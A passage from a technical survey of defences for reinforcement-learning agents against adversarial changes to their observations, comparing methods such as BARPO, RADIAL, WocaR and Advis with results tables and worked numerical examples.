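|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Penalty for changed actions | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

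BARPO did best under attack on all four robots, although its lead over the penalty on Hopper is within the noise of 50 test episodes. Without attacks, its return was 4 to 7 per cent lower than the standard agent's on Ant and HalfCheetah, but higher on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant and HalfCheetah, its average return would be higher than the standard agent's if attackers disrupted only about 6 per cent of episodes.

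An Ant agent that earns 5,024 normally and 2,825 under attack is better in both conditions than one that earns 1,709 and 1,648, so most of the loss from plain robust training was avoidable. The older penalty also beat plain robust training in both conditions on Ant, so not every defence loses as much. Nobody has yet shown how much of the remaining loss is avoidable. Under the worst attack, BARPO's agents still lost between 34 and 64 per cent of their return.

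### Attacks that leave the task solvable

An attacker that is too strong can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent will recover even if an attacker hides almost everything from it. If the attacker hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, no amount of training will get the agent across. A fixed perturbation budget is therefore either too weak in open country or too strong on the bridge.

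Their solution limits how much value an attack may destroy. An attack counts as reward-preserving at level α if the best policy adapted to it can still earn at least

worst value + α × (normal value − worst value)

from every state and action. Suppose crossing the bridge is normally worth 10 and the worst attack lowers this to −2. With α = 0.3, the attacker must leave a policy that can earn at least −2 + 0.3 × 12 = 1.6. The present agent need not be able to earn that much yet.

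The choice of α also affects which risks the agent will take. It compares actions roughly by

α × normal value + (1 − α) × worst value

Suppose a short route is worth 10 normally and 0 under the worst attack, while a detour is worth 8 and 2. The agent scores each route by giving the normal value a weight of α and the value under attack a weight of 1 − α. With α = 0.3, the short route scores 3 and the detour 3.8, so the agent takes the detour. With α = 0.75, the scores are 7.5 and 6.5, so it takes the short route. The rule is only approximate, because there may be no attack that produces exactly these values.

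Schott and colleagues illustrated the idea on a grid with one goal and several fatal cells, where the attacker could change the results of the agent's moves. An agent that planned for the worst attack never went to the goal, because it rated the path as too dangerous. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal.

One defence for neural networks trains agents against attacks whose direction and size are chosen separately. A second network predicts the return for each size, and the attacker uses this prediction to adjust the size from state to state. With intermediate values of α, agents withstood attacks of many sizes and kept their ordinary performance. They did better than agents trained with attacks of one fixed size or of random sizes.

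Reward-preserving attacks and BARPO both weaken the attacker during training. BARPO does this to make it easier for gradient ascent to reach a better policy, while reward-preserving attacks do it so that a good policy still exists.

### Extra data, training time and testing

Alternating training needs more experience because two programs have to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary training. They used 10 million steps for both methods on Ant.

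In September 2026 Andam and colleagues introduced Advis, which estimates the return under attack from episodes that the agent has already played. It uses importance sampling, a method that gives each recorded episode more or less weight depending on how likely it would have been under a different policy. The weight of an episode is

[ p̂(a₁) / p(a₁) ] × [ p̂(a₂) / p(a₂) ] × …

where p is the probability with which the agent took each action and p̂ is a pessimistic probability like RADIAL's.

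Suppose a one-step task gives a reward of 10 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The agent takes the good action 80 per cent of the time, and an attacker could lower this to 60 per cent. In ten episodes recorded without an attack, the agent took the good action eight times and the bad one twice. Each good episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each bad one a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The estimated return under attack is (8 × 0.75 × 10 + 2 × 2 × 0)/10 = 6, which equals the true value of 0.6 × 10 and was found without running an attack.

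Long episodes are harder because the weights multiply. After 20 good actions in a row, the weight is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, so a few unusual episodes can dominate the estimate. Advis therefore works with short stretches of play, limits extreme weights and raises the attack budget gradually during training.

Andam and colleagues compared six methods, training each agent for 2 million steps. The table gives the return without an attack, the lowest return under three kinds of learned attacker, and the training time on HalfCheetah as a multiple of ordinary PPO's. The time for Advis comes from a version with a batch size close to that of the other methods.

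| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for changed actions | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
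| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three robots and took the least extra time, so robust training doesn't always require a second learner, as alternating training does. It may still need some extra data, given the proofs that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning.

Advis still lost return in ordinary play. It had the lowest return of the six methods on Hopper, and on Walker2d it earned 4,627, compared with 6,403 for WocaR. Under attack on Walker2d, Advis did better than the penalty when averaged over the most damaging 1 or 2 per cent of attackers, but worse over a larger share.

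Andam and colleagues measured a score of −89 for WocaR on HalfCheetah, far below the 2,270 that Li and colleagues measured. Andam's team tested each method by itself, whereas earlier studies had often added the penalty for changed actions to other methods. They also used many more attackers. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

Testing also took a lot of computation. Each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in typical earlier work. Evaluating the six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot, or nearly a year on a single processor. A smaller test might have been misleading, because when the researchers tried 432 settings of one attack on six defences, the most damaging settings mostly differed from one defence to another.

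### Protecting an agent without retraining it

Some defences leave the trained network alone and change what happens when the agent acts. Those that need the least computation filter each observation before the network receives it. One such filter rounds the input to 16 levels, which can remove very small changes. In tests by Mohan and colleagues, however, this rounding lowered the DQN landing agent's score under the one-step attack from 0.793 to 0.547. The agent receives only eight numbers, and rounding them coarsely can destroy more useful information than the attack does.

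A filter has no information about which actions are dangerous. Venkatesh and colleagues' cautious rule avoids this problem by comparing each action's worst-case value over the states the agent could be in. To find out whether the protection comes from this rule or from training with it, the researchers tested agents trained in two ways, each with both the usual rule and the cautious one.

Most of the protection came from the cautious rule. On the continuous grid, agents trained with the usual Q-learning target averaged −17.6 against learned attackers with the usual rule and 2.3 with the cautious one. On CartPole, the researchers applied the cautious rule to an ordinary agent that had never trained with altered observations. Its average score under random noise rose from 291 to the maximum of 500. Each of these tests covered only five agents.

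This rule slows every decision. Choosing an action took 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid, 6.8 times on the 5 × 5 grid and 34 times on CartPole, where it still took only about a millisecond. The slowdown depends on how many possible states the agent checks, so it could be much greater with camera images. The protection also has limits. In a smaller CartPole test with two agents and false readings of the pole, doubling the attack budget cut the lowest average score from 500 to about 140.

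### Changes that the designers did not assume

Nearly all these methods protect an agent against changes up to a stated size, usually set as a limit on how much any single number in the observation may change. Korkmaz took Atari agents trained with the 2020 penalty or RADIAL and tested them on other kinds of change, such as brightening, blurring, rotating or shifting the picture. An attacker can make these changes without access to the network's weights, and a badly mounted camera could cause some of them by accident.

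The table shows the damage on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete collapse). The rotations were 1.4 degrees in Bank Heist and 3 degrees in Pong, and the shifts were one or two pixels in each direction.

| Game and change | Ordinary agent | Penalty | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist, brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| Bank Heist, blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| Bank Heist, rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
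| Bank Heist, shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong, blur | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Pong, rotation | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong, shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Robust training gave almost no protection against most of these changes. The exception was blur in Bank Heist, which barely harmed the agent trained with the penalty.

Korkmaz goes further and concludes that ordinary agents are more robust than specially trained ones. The table does not support this, because the ordinary agents collapsed as well. Tests that varied the size of the change provide stronger evidence. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, made a robustly trained agent collapse but hardly affected an ordinary one, so robust training did harm for at least this kind of change.

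Korkmaz argues that crafted changes mostly add fine detail to a picture, so an agent trained to withstand them may become more sensitive to broad changes, such as changes in brightness. Measurements of the altered pictures support this distinction between the two kinds of change, but they do not show what the agents had learned to rely on.

Protection against one attack can fail to carry over to another with the same budget. Andam and colleagues' PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d trained against an attacker that chooses harmful actions. Its return was 3,737 against attackers of that type, but only 1,624 against attackers that follow the gradient of an estimate of future reward. This gap comes from the training method, since training against a wider range of attackers could narrow it.

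A designer has to assume some limit on the attacker, because if the attacker can replace the observation with anything at all, the observation gives the agent no information and no training can help. The permitted changes could include brightness, rotation and blur as well as small changes to each pixel, but permitting more changes also lets the attacker make more pairs of states look alike. Where those states call for different actions, the agent has to remember enough to tell them apart or earn a lower return in ordinary play.
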